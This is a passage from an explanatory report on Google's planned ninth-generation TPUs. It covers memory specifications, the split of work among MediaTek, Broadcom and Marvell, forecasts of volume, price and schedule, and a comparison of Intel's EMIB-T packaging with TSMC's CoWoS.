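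Agents could benefit especially because their key-value caches grow as they read the results of each step. More SRAM might also let an agent's data stay on the chip while ordinary code runs between the model's turns. This is an inference, and it would work only if the chip didn't need the space for other users.

"Two to three times" is also hard to interpret because none of these reports gives a figure for Humufish. If Humufish matched the 8i, which has 384 megabytes, Triggerfish would have 768 to 1,152. If it matched the 8t, which has 128, Triggerfish would have 256 to 384, no more than the 8i.

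#### HBM4E

HBM4E is a faster version of HBM4. Google's 8i and Nvidia's Rubin processor each have 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, but Tom's Hardware puts the 8i's HBM3E at 8.6 terabytes a second and Rubin's HBM4 at 22. Much of the increase in memory speed over today's TPUs could therefore come with Humufish, and Triggerfish would add a further increase. Faster memory would shorten the model's turns in an agent's loop but would not speed up the ordinary code that runs between them.

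Sources disagree about whether this would be a difference. In April FUNDA said Humufish would use HBM4E, but by June Kuo and Mujtaba both said it would use HBM4. Kuo had written in May that some of the chip's specifications were not final, so Google may have changed the memory. FUNDA may also have been wrong.

#### One chip for training and inference

FundaAI expected Triggerfish to handle both training and inference. That would be a return to Google's earlier practice, although TweakTown calls it a first for a Google TPU. Before the eighth generation, Google generally used one chip for both jobs (Quartz, 2026), though the first TPU could only do inference. The eighth generation's split between the 8t and 8i is not strict, since Vahdat notes that both can run various workloads.

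Reinforcement learning gives Google a plausible reason to recombine training and inference on one chip. The model attempts tasks, which is inference, and then learns from the results, which is training. With separate groups of chips for each, the operator has to copy the updated model from one group to the other, and one group may sit idle while the other works. Chips that can do both jobs could alternate between them.

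This is an inference from how reinforcement learning works. But Google split the eighth generation into specialised chips because they are more efficient, so a combined chip would probably lose some of that efficiency. Kuo's emphasis also differed slightly from FundaAI's. He described Triggerfish as a version of Humufish with stronger inference, and mode-switching as one possible use for the new die. Triggerfish may be mainly an inference chip that can also train.

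### Who would package Triggerfish?

The June reports don't identify a packager for Triggerfish. Intel is a reasonable guess because Kuo described the chip as an extension of Humufish, and keeping EMIB-T would save Google from redesigning the package around another supplier's method. That might not save much work, since two to three times as much SRAM probably requires a new compute die anyway. Size is also a reason to expect EMIB-T, because if FUNDA is right that Humufish is already too large for CoWoS, an extra die is unlikely to make Triggerfish easier for TSMC to package.

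One later clue is the unverified roadmap that EconoTimes described in November, which includes a TPU "v9t" with HBM4E and EMIB-T. The memory matches Triggerfish, but EconoTimes doesn't connect the two, and the "t" may stand for training, as it does in 8t. FUNDA's April description of Humufish also included HBM4E, so v9t could be Humufish under another name.

### How many chips, and at what price?

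In June, Kuo estimated four to five million Humufish over the chip's life and one to two million Triggerfish, at about 30% more per chip.

In April, FUNDA forecast 300,000 Humufish units in the fourth quarter of 2027 and 2.2 million in 2028. That makes 2.5 million by the end of 2028, which is compatible with Kuo's total if Google keeps buying the chip in 2029. But the 2028 figure is well below the "more than three million" TPUs that Intel would reportedly package that year. FUNDA's forecast may have been too low, since Mujtaba passed on an estimate of 3.5 million Humufish by the end of 2028. Or Intel's order may include some Triggerfish, though none of these sources reports that.

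FUNDA put the price of a Humufish at $10,000, compared with $4,500 for a Zebrafish. Adding Kuo's 30% gives a price of about $13,000 for a Triggerfish. On those figures, Google would spend $40 billion to $50 billion on Humufish and $13 billion to $26 billion on Triggerfish. These totals are rough because they combine one analyst's prices with another's volumes. Bernstein estimated that EMIB would cost a few hundred dollars a chip, so Intel's packaging would be a small part of the price.

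Forecasts for "v9" as a whole are much higher. TrendForce relays an estimate from the brokerage Fubon that Google plans to order 12 to 15 million v9 processors in 2028 alone. Kuo's figures for Humufish and Triggerfish total five to seven million over their lifetimes. Fubon's number probably includes Broadcom's chip, but the two estimates may still be incompatible. Forecasts also change quickly. In April FUNDA expected Google to receive about seven million TPUs of all kinds in 2027, and by June Mujtaba put the figure at 10 to 11 million.

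### When would production start?

FundaAI expected Humufish in the third quarter of 2027, KGI in the fourth quarter, and Counterpoint in late 2027. FundaAI and Kuo both expected Triggerfish production to start near the end of that year.

TrendForce reported after the July earnings call that MediaTek expects its second AI chip in early 2028. If that chip is Humufish, as most observers believe, production would start about two quarters later than FundaAI expected.

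Part of the gap may come from different definitions of "production". TSMC has to start the wafers months before finished chips ship, so one person could date production to late 2027 and another to early 2028 while describing the same schedule. That could reconcile MediaTek's date with KGI's, but it less convincingly explains a gap of two quarters.

A later report suggests a real delay. In October, EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relayed a Commercial Times article that attributed the delay to design revisions. The newspaper, citing institutional investors, put the first tape-out in January 2027 and the first shipments in the first quarter of 2028. An interval of about a year looks realistic given MediaTek's previous TPU, Zebrafish. According to FUNDA, a Zebrafish tape-out failed in the second half of 2025, and MediaTek planned to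 increase output in the fourth quarter of 2026.

Early 2028 is the best available date for Humufish because it comes from MediaTek, which knows its own schedule better than outside analysts do, and the October report is consistent with it. None of these later reports gives a new date for Triggerfish. If Triggerfish still follows Humufish by one quarter, as FundaAI expected, its production would begin around the second quarter of 2028.

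## What does MediaTek do for Google, and why not leave it all to Broadcom?

For the chips it develops with MediaTek, Google designs the compute die and buys the memory itself. MediaTek supplies the I/O die and does much of the work to turn the design into finished chips. Google leaves more of the job to Broadcom, including buying the memory, and pays extra for that. Counterpoint Research gave this account in April 2026, and it considers the eighth generation of TPUs Google's first major step away from relying on Broadcom alone.

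### Two ways to buy a custom chip

Broadcom's arrangement is known as turnkey because the customer receives a ready-to-use product. Google decides what the chip must do, and Broadcom supplies much of the design, buys the HBM, books the manufacturing and delivers the chips. The split arrangement with MediaTek is closer to customer-owned tooling, in which the customer owns more of the design and deals directly with more of the suppliers.

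| Stage | Turnkey, with Broadcom | Split, with MediaTek |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the chip must do | Google | Google |
| Designing the compute die | Google and Broadcom | Google |
| Designing the I/O die | Broadcom | MediaTek |
| Back-end work, such as physical layout | Broadcom | MediaTek, with Google |
| Buying the HBM | Broadcom, which adds a markup | Google |
| Fabricating the dies | TSMC | TSMC |
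| Packaging | TSMC | TSMC for Zebrafish; reportedly Intel for Humufish |
| Managing production | Broadcom | MediaTek |

The division of work is probably less clear-cut than the table shows. According to Kuo, TSMC wanted MediaTek to order the wafers for Humufish's compute die, so as of May Google and MediaTek had probably not settled who would order them.

MediaTek's share of the work may also be growing. On the company's April earnings call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked whether it could also design the compute die of its second AI chip (MediaTek, 2026). Tsai, the chief executive, wouldn't discuss a customer's chip architecture, but said that MediaTek was adding more value in both silicon and packaging, and that the second chip would be bigger and cost more. Chen of Citi, also on the call, understood MediaTek to be moving beyond SerDes (the circuits that send data off the chip) into integration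 and back-end design.

TweakTown describes Triggerfish as MediaTek's first exclusive order for a core TPU. "Exclusive" may mean only that Google has no other outside design partner for the chip, not that MediaTek designs all of it.

### The memory markup

Counterpoint considers memory the main reason for the change. It estimates that a turnkey supplier adds 15% to 20% to the price of the HBM it buys for a customer.

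If each chip carried $3,000 of HBM (an illustrative figure, not a reported price), the markup would be $450 to $600 per chip. Google would avoid paying $1.35 billion to $1.8 billion on the three million chips that Intel would reportedly package in 2028.

The saving rises with the price of memory, which has gone up. 박 (2026), in *스마트폰 한파 맞은 AP 양강…미디어텍·퀄컴, AI·車로 돌파구*, blamed memory prices for part of this year's slump in phone sales. Humufish also reportedly has twelve stacks of HBM, compared with eight in Ironwood, so the $3,000 figure may be too low.

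Google would not save the whole markup, because Broadcom does some work in return for it. The buyer has to reserve the memory long in advance, pay for it and hold it until the packager needs it. Broadcom had built up stock to secure supply and ended its second fiscal quarter with $4.33 billion of inventory, according to VectorShift's transcript of its June earnings call. Dolphin Research's *AVGO (Trans)* (2026) records that Broadcom had also locked in wafers and HBM for its 2026 and 2027 fiscal years. In the split model, Google takes on the memory buying, and perhaps also the loss when a packaging fault ruins good HBM. Still, Google is big enough to negotiate directly with the memory makers, so it would probably save most of the markup.

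Google may save even more on the rest of the chip. A markup of 15% to 20% on memory is a gross margin of 13% to 17%, while Broadcom's semiconductor division earns about 70%. MediaTek's gross margin is about 46%. If a similar gap applies to TPUs, Google would pay MediaTek less than it would pay Broadcom for the same work.

But these are averages across very different products. Broadcom's finance chief said in June that TPUs earn lower margins than the company's networking chips, and MediaTek's finance chief, David Ku, said that the gross margin on each AI project depends on its business model. A second supplier also gives Google more leverage when it negotiates the price of the chips it still buys from Broadcom.

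### Why SerDes limits the competition

A cheaper supplier is useful only if it can build the I/O die, and the hardest part of that die is the SerDes, short for serialiser/deserialiser. Inside a die, data travels along many relatively slow wires. A SerDes at the edge merges the data from these wires into one very fast stream, and a matching circuit at the other end separates it again.

Google links thousands of TPUs into one system, and they exchange results constantly during training. Each chip has room for only so many outside connections, so the speed of each connection limits how much data the chip can exchange. A chip that has to send 10 terabits a second, again a round number, would need about 90 channels at Ironwood's 112 gigabits a second per channel, 30 at 336 gigabits, and 23 at 448 gigabits.

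High speeds are difficult because copper weakens and smears the signal. At 336 gigabits a second, a pulse lasts only about six trillionths of a second, even if it carries two bits. The pulses blur together on the way, and the receiving circuit has to recover the original data. Engineers can't fully trust simulations of such circuits, so they build test chips. A design that works on one manufacturing process also needs reworking for the next. A company without a working SerDes at the required speed can't compete for the I/O die, however little it charges.

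MediaTek won a major share of the ninth-generation orders with its 336G SerDes circuits, according to a Commercial Times report relayed by TrendForce. The tenth generation will reportedly need 400G/448G circuits, which have a raw speed of roughly 448 gigabits per second and deliver 400 after error correction and other overhead. The newspaper expected MediaTek's version, in development on a 2-nanometre process, to be ready in the second half of 2027. If MediaTek validates it on time, the company could compete with Broadcom for tenth-generation orders.

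Broadcom seems to be ahead in SerDes. In June 2026 its chief executive, Hock Tan, described its 200G and 400G SerDes as industry-leading. Its lead could be a year or more, but companies use the word "ready" loosely, and a circuit that works in a laboratory may be far from mass production. In April, MediaTek reported successful test chips for its own next-generation data-centre technologies, which include 400G SerDes.

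Putting the SerDes on a separate I/O die probably makes it easier for Google to change suppliers. Google could keep most of its compute die and pair it with another company's I/O die if both used the same short link. In a single large die, changing the SerDes would affect the whole layout.

### What Broadcom keeps

Google is keeping Broadcom as a TPU partner. In an April 2026 filing, Broadcom disclosed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of TPUs, and a second agreement to supply networking and other parts for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) applies the 2031 date to the TPUs too, but the filing ties it most clearly to the networking agreement. The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

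An analyst asked Tan in June whether the agreement guaranteed Broadcom a fixed amount of business or a share of Google's orders. He answered that it was a commitment to "a very substantial dollar amount" and that he expected Google to have "some diversity of sources". Because the market is growing so fast, Google could spend more with Broadcom every year and still give it a smaller share of its TPUs.

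By September, according to SiliconANGLE, Tan was forecasting that Broadcom's annual processor sales to Google would be in the tens of billions of dollars for several years. Broadcom also supplies TPU-based computing to Anthropic, an AI developer, which will get access to about 3.5 gigawatts more through Broadcom from 2027. Broadcom is also reportedly handling the unreleased TPU v8p. Google has good reason to keep Broadcom, which has worked on most TPUs so far, while MediaTek only began shipping its first AI accelerator in September.

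Tan has long argued that customers will struggle to take this work in-house. Constellation Research's *Broadcom CEO comments highlight build vs. buy AI debate* quotes him calling customer tooling "an overblown hypothesis". According to a summary of an article in The Register, he said on an earnings call in early 2026 that AI companies could not successfully design and deploy their own chips for many years, citing the difficulty of finding talent, producing at scale, packaging and networking.

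Tan has also acknowledged, in a Bloomberg interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Hock Tan on competition*, that Google wanted to design chips itself with help from smaller partners, so Broadcom now competes "against my own customer".

Tan has an interest in saying that customers need Broadcom, but the difficulties he lists are real. Google's arrangement with MediaTek partly supports his argument, because Google still relies on an outside company for SerDes and back-end work. But MediaTek is now shipping chips, which is evidence against the idea that only a turnkey supplier can deliver.

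Investors have still worried about Broadcom's position. By mid-July its shares had fallen about 20% from their peak, and TechNews' *博通從史高摔 2 成 大摩：聯發科搶食 TPU 疑慮過頭* (2026) gave MediaTek's TPU orders as one reason. Morgan Stanley thought the fears were overdone and still considered Broadcom a core beneficiary of AI spending. In April, analysts cited by Commercial Times also expected Google to keep both suppliers into the tenth TPU generation, TrendForce reported.

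### Marvell

Marvell, an American designer of custom and networking chips, is the third company named in these reports. DIGITIMES's *Google TPU訂單大搬風 聯發科、Marvell、博通三分天下* (2026) describes TPU orders as divided among MediaTek, Marvell and Broadcom, though not necessarily equally. Counterpoint refers to Marvell's "expanding custom silicon engagement with Google", and Tan named Marvell in the Bloomberg interview as one of the smaller partners helping Google design for itself.

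That is good evidence of some relationship, but it doesn't show what Marvell makes. The analysts who name design partners for Humufish, Triggerfish and v8p don't include Marvell. Marvell may be working on a supporting chip or a later TPU.

### MediaTek's results and targets

MediaTek has repeatedly raised its forecasts for AI chips. *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (The Star, October 2025) reported a target in the billions, and the company has since given much more specific targets.

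| Date of forecast | Data-centre AI chip revenue in 2026 | Expectation for 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | More than $1 billion | "Multiple billion" dollars | MediaTek |
| April 2026 | About $2 billion in the fourth quarter | 10–15% of a market worth $70–80 billion | MediaTek |
| July 2026 | More than $2 billion | 15–20% of a market worth $80 billion | Taipei Times; TrendForce |
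| October 2026 | About $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About $16 billion, or roughly 20% of the market | TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026) |

At FUNDA's estimate of $4,500 per Zebrafish, $16 billion would be about 3.6 million chips. But the share of revenue may understate MediaTek's importance to Google. If Google buys the memory for MediaTek's chips, MediaTek's sales shouldn't include the memory's cost, whereas Broadcom's turnkey sales do. Counterpoint expects MediaTek to ship nearly five million custom AI server chips in 2028, up from about 400,000 in 2026. That would be about 26% of all custom AI server chips shipped that year and would put MediaTek second to Broadcom.

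In the third quarter of 2026, MediaTek's revenue rose 18.3% from a year earlier to NT$168.1 billion (about $5.2 billion), and its net income rose 10.8% to NT$28.2 billion. AI accelerators could have contributed only a little, since Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’* (2026) dates the first shipments to September, the last month of the quarter. Most of the growth came from chips for tablets, PCs, cars and networking equipment, while phone revenue fell 17%.

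Liu (2026), in *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%*, reported that MediaTek expects its total revenue to grow by as much as 32% from the third quarter to the fourth. That is an increase of at most $1.7 billion, less than the $2.5 billion expected from AI accelerators in the fourth quarter. MediaTek therefore seems to expect its other sales to shrink, unless the September shipments were larger than they appear. AI accelerators would make up more than a third of its fourth-quarter revenue, within months of the first shipment.

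Analysts expect MediaTek's revenue from custom AI chips to keep growing. The consensus forecast in *MediaTek's AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026) is NT$535 billion in 2027 and NT$1.4 trillion in 2028, or about $16 billion and $43 billion at October's exchange rate. Three million Humufish at FUNDA's estimated price of $10,000 would bring in $30 billion, so MediaTek would probably need Humufish to arrive on time and in large numbers to reach the 2028 figure.

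MediaTek has also found a second customer for its custom AI chips. It didn't give a name, but said that the customer is not Chinese and that revenue will begin in 2028.

### The risks of a newer partner

MediaTek has now shipped its first accelerator, slightly before the quarter in which it had promised volume production. It had a difficult start if FUNDA is right that a Zebrafish tape-out failed in 2025. In April, Counterpoint was still describing modifications to the TPU's I/O die, which is MediaTek's part of the chip.

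The second accelerator is larger, and its schedule has already slipped. In April MediaTek was aiming to start mass production by the end of 2027. By July the date was early 2028, and in October Tsai called the first quarter of 2028 "on track", which was true only of the newer date. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028*, reported that executives were responding to rumours of a delay and of poor yields in Intel's packaging. A delay of a few months is common for a chip this complicated, but it would affect Google if it had planned data centres around the original date.

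Packaging adds to the risk because MediaTek is using Intel's EMIB-T for the first time on a product of this size. The Goldman Sachs analyst asked in April whether MediaTek had a backup plan. Tsai replied that the company was investing in two packaging technologies and had "no doubt" that it would deliver good yields, but he didn't say whether Humufish could switch from one to the other.

Wafers may be scarce too. A Bank of America analyst asked how MediaTek would divide a limited supply between Google's chips and its own products, and Ku declined to say. Weak phone sales may make the choice easier for now. Money should be less of a problem. MediaTek raised $3.9 billion, partly to secure manufacturing capacity and components, by selling convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. Nvidia bought $3.5 billion of the bonds. Alphabet, Google's parent, also bought some, which gives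 it a small financial interest in MediaTek's success.

Google could limit the damage from a late MediaTek chip by buying more from Broadcom, but not at short notice. Broadcom would need wafers, memory and packaging that other customers also want, and its TPU would not be a drop-in replacement for Humufish. Both companies also depend on TSMC, which Tsai calls MediaTek's "most important partner", to fabricate their chips. Adding MediaTek therefore does not give Google a second manufacturer of compute dies.

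## How does Intel's packaging differ from TSMC's?

TSMC's CoWoS places all the dies on a wide layer called an interposer. Intel's EMIB has no interposer because its small bridges sit inside the substrate. TSMC's CoWoS-L also has bridges and is the closer rival to EMIB for a chip as large as Humufish.

### CoWoS-S

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. In CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. TSMC makes the interposers first, many to a wafer, as its engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues explain in *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*. It gives the wafer several layers of copper wiring and through-silicon vias, which are vertical connections through the silicon. It also adds capacitors, which hold a small reserve of charge close to the dies.

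TSMC then bonds tested compute dies and HBM stacks side by side onto the wafer using microbumps, tiny solder connections 30 to 60 micrometres apart. Next, it cuts the wafer into modules, each with a full set of dies, and mounts each module on a substrate.

A signal to memory travels from the compute die down through a microbump, sideways along the interposer's wiring, and up into the HBM stack. Power passes through the substrate and then the vias, and reaches the dies from directly underneath.

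TSMC prints the interposer's wiring by lithography, so the reticle limit applies to it as it does to a compute die. To go beyond the limit, TSMC prints neighbouring patches that join at their edges, which is called stitching. With four masks it reached about 2,500 square millimetres, or three reticles. (Hu and colleagues count a reticle as 830 square millimetres, slightly less than the usual 858.) Beyond that, printing slows, the wires become harder to line up at the joins, and a single defect can ruin a very large piece of silicon. TSMC's *CoWoS®* page gives the maximum as 3.3 reticles, about 2,700 square millimetres, and recommends other versions of CoWoS for anything larger.

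### CoWoS-L

CoWoS-L replaces the single piece of silicon with several small bridges in a layer of moulding compound, a hard plastic-like filler. TSMC builds vertical metal connections on a temporary carrier wafer, places tested bridges among them, fills the gaps with the compound and polishes the surface flat. It then adds a redistribution layer (metal wiring in an insulating material) on top and bonds the compute dies and memory to it. After sealing the dies in more compound, TSMC adds another redistribution layer and larger solder bumps underneath, then mounts the module on a substrate.

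Most traffic between neighbouring dies goes through the bridges, whose copper lines can be as narrow as 0.8 micrometres. Power reaches the dies through the vertical connections in the compound or through vias in the bridges. Hu and colleagues describe a test package with three compute dies, eight HBM stacks and more than ten bridges on a 43 by 58 millimetre interposer. No piece of silicon in the interposer was large enough to need stitching.

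### EMIB and EMIB-T

With EMIB, the connections between dies are built into the substrate before any die is attached. Intel's *Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge (EMIB) revolutionizes chip packaging interconnect technology* (2025) explains that the bridges come from a separate wafer. Adhesive holds each one in a cavity in the substrate, and further layers of insulation and metal go on top. An account on SemiWiki adds that the manufacturer then drills and plates vias through these layers. Intel attaches the compute dies and memory last, using ordinary assembly methods.

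Each die has two kinds of bump on its underside. Closely spaced bumps at the edge connect to the bridge, which carries signals to the neighbouring die. Widely spaced bumps elsewhere connect to the substrate's wiring and carry everything else, including power.

EMIB-T keeps this arrangement but uses a more complicated bridge, with through-silicon vias, capacitors and extra metal. Intel gave many of the details at the 2026 ECTC, the main packaging conference. In *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) describe a bridge with ten metal layers, four of which carry signals.

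Intel's EMIB-T and TSMC's CoWoS-L are very similar. Both connect neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges with vertical vias. CoWoS-L's bridges sit in an additional layer between the dies and the substrate, while EMIB-T's sit in the substrate itself. Much of the press's praise for EMIB compares it with a giant silicon interposer, which TSMC would not use for a package this large.

### Rectangles on a round wafer

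Rectangular interposers, like dies, leave part of a round wafer's edge unused, and larger rectangles tend to waste more. For example, TSMC's test interposer measures 43 by 58 millimetres. A regular grid fits 20 of them on a 300-millimetre wafer, in two middle rows of six and two outer rows of four. They cover about 49,900 of the wafer's roughly 70,700 square millimetres, or 71%.

An eight-reticle interposer uses the wafer less efficiently. If it measures 68 by 101 millimetres, only six fit on the wafer in a regular grid, covering 58% of its area.

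Bridges are much smaller. One that Intel tested measures 3 by 18 millimetres, according to Ahmad and colleagues. About 1,200 of those fit on a wafer and cover 92% of it. (These counts ignore the width of the saw cuts and the unusable rim of the wafer, both of which would lower the numbers a little.)

Intel's own figures are close to these. In *Intel Foundry’s Advanced Packaging Innovations Lead the Industry*, Gardner puts wafer use at about 90% for EMIB-T's bridges and as low as 60% for interposers larger than eight reticles. Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging and test business, has an interest in the comparison, but small bridges do fit on a round wafer with less waste than large interposers.

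How much this difference matters is less clear. No eight-reticle silicon interposer exists for comparison, because CoWoS-S stops at 3.3 reticles. Futurum Group's *Packaging the AI Frontier* (2026), an analyst paper that relies heavily on Intel's material, attributes the 60% to an interposer made of redistribution layers. So in CoWoS-L, the wasted rim is mostly moulding compound and wiring on a temporary carrier. Gardner acknowledges that TSMC can cut its small bridges from a silicon wafer about as efficiently as Intel can. TSMC's loss is in processing capacity, because each round carrier takes the same machine time whether it yields six interposers or ten.

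The percentages understate Intel's advantage in another way, because Intel clearly needs much less wafer processing for each package. A package with 20 bridges of the tested size would use 1,080 square millimetres of bridge silicon, so one wafer would supply about 60 packages. A TSMC carrier holds six interposers, each the size of eight reticles. Real bridges vary in size, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

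Much of the work moves to the substrate, which has to hold the bridges in exactly the right places. This makes the substrate harder to produce, which is why Kuo treated substrate supply as a limit on Humufish. However, manufacturers make substrates on large rectangular panels, which rectangular packages fit with little waste.

### Getting power past the bridge

AI chips run at low voltages, so they need very large currents. For example, a chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts would draw 1,250 amperes. Everything the current passes through has some resistance, and the power lost as heat rises with the square of the current.

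*Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era*, an Intel white paper (Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen, 2026), puts this loss at 89 watts for a 1,000-watt processor and 2,222 watts for a 5,000-watt one. If the design otherwise stays the same, five times the power means 25 times the loss. Resistance also lowers the voltage that reaches the circuits. Engineers can raise the supply voltage to leave a safety margin, but that also wastes power.

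According to Tom's Hardware, Intel left vias out of the ordinary EMIB bridge to keep it simple and cheap, so power can't come straight up to the part of the die above a bridge. It rises beside the bridge, then spreads sideways through the package and the die's own wiring. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details new advanced packaging breakthroughs* calls this path "cantilevered", like a balcony with support at only one end.

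The detour adds resistance and concentrates current in the bumps nearest the bridge's edge, which can make them less reliable. It also reduces the power reaching the circuits above the bridge. When the bridge leads to an HBM stack, those circuits drive the memory's thousands of wires.

HBM4 makes the problem worse because each stack has 2,048 data wires, twice as many as the stacks in Ironwood, and its interface needs additional supply voltages. The wiring for those voltages takes up room in the bridge, which leaves less for the signals. Intel is designing EMIB-T for HBM4E at 12 gigabits a second on each wire, compared with about 7 in Ironwood. A single stack would deliver more than three times as much data per second as one of Ironwood's, all of it through circuits above a bridge.

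EMIB-T sends current straight up through vias in the bridge. Ahmad and colleagues report Intel's claim that these vias reduce the steady voltage drop by 68% to 80%. If ordinary EMIB lost 50 millivolts on the way to the memory interface, EMIB-T would lose 10 to 16 millivolts.

When thousands of circuits switch at once, they need a burst of current sooner than the supply on the circuit board can deliver it. The capacitors inside the bridge can provide it from less than a millimetre away. Intel claims that they cut the package's impedance, its resistance to changing currents, by more than 82% compared with an EMIB-T package without them.

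EMIB-T also adds ground planes, according to SemiAnalysis statements quoted in 龙's *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*. A ground plane is a sheet or mesh of metal at zero volts. It gives currents an easy path back to the supply and shields signal wires from one another, which matters more when power and signals share a bridge.

Intel has also simulated the memory signals. At 12 gigabits a second, the receiving circuit could read the signal reliably for about 67% of the time allotted to each bit. With a modest change to the circuit, the share stayed above 60% at speeds up to 16 gigabits a second. These are good results, but a simulation can leave out some of the noise and manufacturing variation in a real package.

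EMIB-T doesn't put Intel ahead of TSMC on power delivery. CoWoS-S brings power up through its interposer, and the CoWoS-L bridges that Hu and colleagues described in 2023 already had vias and capacitors. Those capacitors hold about 1,100 nanofarads per square millimetre, roughly twice the 500 that Intel has disclosed for EMIB-T. EMIB-T's vias fix a weakness that EMIB had and CoWoS didn't. Without them, EMIB would be a poor choice for a chip with twelve stacks of HBM4.

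### How large the packages can get

At a press briefing on 4 December, Intel said it had begun making the first batches of a package about 120 millimetres on each side. Intel's first EMIB-T customer has completed a design, according to 권 (2026) in *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산*. The 120-millimetre package has 20 bridges and about 2.25 times the area of the previous class, which had 12 bridges and measured about 80 by 80 millimetres.

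The bigger package can hold four compute dies and twelve HBM stacks, according to a report that TrendForce relayed. FUNDA gave the same numbers for Humufish in April. But the first customer may be someone other than Google, because Intel didn't name it and the Commercial Times had put Humufish's first tape-out in January 2027, after the briefing.

Both companies give package sizes in reticles, but they measure different things. GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026) explains that Intel adds up the area of the compute and memory dies, while TSMC measures the interposer beneath them. Because dies always have gaps between them, nine reticles of dies would need an interposer larger than nine reticles. Other figures cover the whole package. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, describe a test package Intel has shown, 240 millimetres on each side,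 as 67 reticles. 李 (2026), in *英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产*, puts a similar planned package at more than 40 reticles. That figure is presumably lower because it counts only the dies.

| Package | Size in reticles | What it would hold | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, about 120 × 120 mm | 9 (dies) | 4 compute dies, 12 HBM stacks, 20 or more bridges | First batches, December 2026 | 권; TrendForce |
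| Intel, 120 × 180 mm | More than 12 (dies) | At least 16 or more than 24 HBM stacks (sources differ), 30 to 38 or more bridges | Planned for 2028 | Gardner; TrendForce |
| Intel, about 240 × 240 mm | More than 40 (dies) | More than 200 bridges | In development, no date | 권; 李 |
| TSMC CoWoS-S | Up to 3.3 (interposer) | Depends on the design | In production | TSMC |
| TSMC CoWoS-L | 3.5 (interposer) | Depends on the design | In production since 2024 | TSMC |
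| TSMC CoWoS, current largest | 5.5 (interposer) | Depends on the design | In production | TSMC |
| TSMC CoWoS, next major step | 14 (interposer) | About 10 compute dies, 20 HBM stacks | Planned for 2028 | TSMC |

Intel currently leads in package size. A nine-reticle EMIB-T package holds well over one and a half times as much silicon as TSMC's 5.5-reticle CoWoS, even if dies covered the whole CoWoS interposer. The two would be much closer by 2028, when TSMC (2026) plans a 14-reticle version that might hold about as much silicon as the package of more than 12 reticles that Intel expects to offer.

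Humufish falls between these dates. FUNDA estimates its size at 9.5 reticles, far beyond what TSMC makes today, but TSMC may have been able to promise something close. A TrendForce analysis from November 2025, carried by I-Connect007, projected that CoWoS-L would reach nine reticles by 2027. It is therefore plausible that only EMIB-T could handle the chip when Google had to decide, as FUNDA argues, but this doesn't show that TSMC could never have packaged it.

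Intel hasn't yet combined its largest package with its densest connections. Placing solder bumps closer together allows more wires to cross each millimetre of a die's edge. Intel spaces them 45 micrometres apart in Granite Rapids, one of its server processors. It has validated a spacing of about 36 micrometres for EMIB-T, but only on packages with two reticles of silicon, and was aiming for 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026. It is still testing a spacing of 25 micrometres. Below that, each bump holds so little solder that short circuits and missing connections become much more likely.

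The 240-millimetre package is further off. The sample Intel showed at the conference was badly warped, according to Ahmad and colleagues, and nobody has announced a product that would need it.

### What CoWoS-L does better

An EMIB bridge connects two dies whose edges face each other, which Chip Scale Review (2022) lists as a limitation of bridges in general. Signals between a compute die in one corner and a die in the opposite corner must pass through the dies in between or use the substrate's much coarser wiring. In CoWoS-L, redistribution layers extend across the whole interposer, above and below the bridges. Their wiring is less dense than a bridge's, but the lines can be as narrow as two micrometres and can run past several dies.

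How much this matters depends on the chip. An analyst who posts as Nutty, quoted by 龙, thinks Humufish can do without the extra freedom. Nutty argues that a chip for inference and agents moves data in fairly regular patterns, so dense links between neighbouring dies are enough, and the additional layer would take up area and complicate manufacturing. That is reasonable for the links between compute dies and their memory, which are always neighbours. It is harder to judge for the links among the four compute dies and four I/O dies, because nobody has published Humufish's layout. If the compute dies sit in a two-by-two block, for example, diagonal pairs meet only at a corner.

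According to the TrendForce analysis, EMIB's bridges also have a small area and can hold only a limited number of wires, which reduces bandwidth and makes signals travel further. The analysis mainly described the older EMIB-M, which has capacitors in its bridges but no vias. EMIB-T's additional metal layers should allow more wires, but they don't help dies that aren't next to each other.

TSMC can also build more into the interposer. It already ships deep-trench capacitors, which hold more charge because they extend down into the silicon. Ahmad and colleagues think TSMC is also ahead on voltage regulators inside the package and "active" bridges, which contain working circuits as well as wires. Intel plans to add both to EMIB. A regulator close to the dies could reduce the losses described above, because power could travel most of the way at a higher voltage and a lower current.

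CoWoS-L's other advantage is its track record. CoWoS has been in volume production since 2012 and CoWoS-L since 2024, and TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages have yields above 98%, according to TrendForce. Intel has made EMIB in volume since 2017 and has shipped more than 150 million units with its earlier methods, EMIB and Foveros (a method of stacking dies). But most of that experience is with simpler bridges and smaller packages. EMIB-T is only now entering production, at a size that neither company has made in volume.

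### Why a chip can't simply switch

The spacing of a die's bumps has to match the wiring beneath them. An interposer has fine wiring everywhere, so a die for CoWoS can have closely spaced bumps across its whole underside, whereas a die for EMIB can have them only above a bridge. One of Intel's test packages had bumps 36 micrometres apart in its densest areas and 110 in its coarsest. A square millimetre fits about 83 bumps at 110 micrometres and 625 at the 40-micrometre spacing typical of CoWoS.

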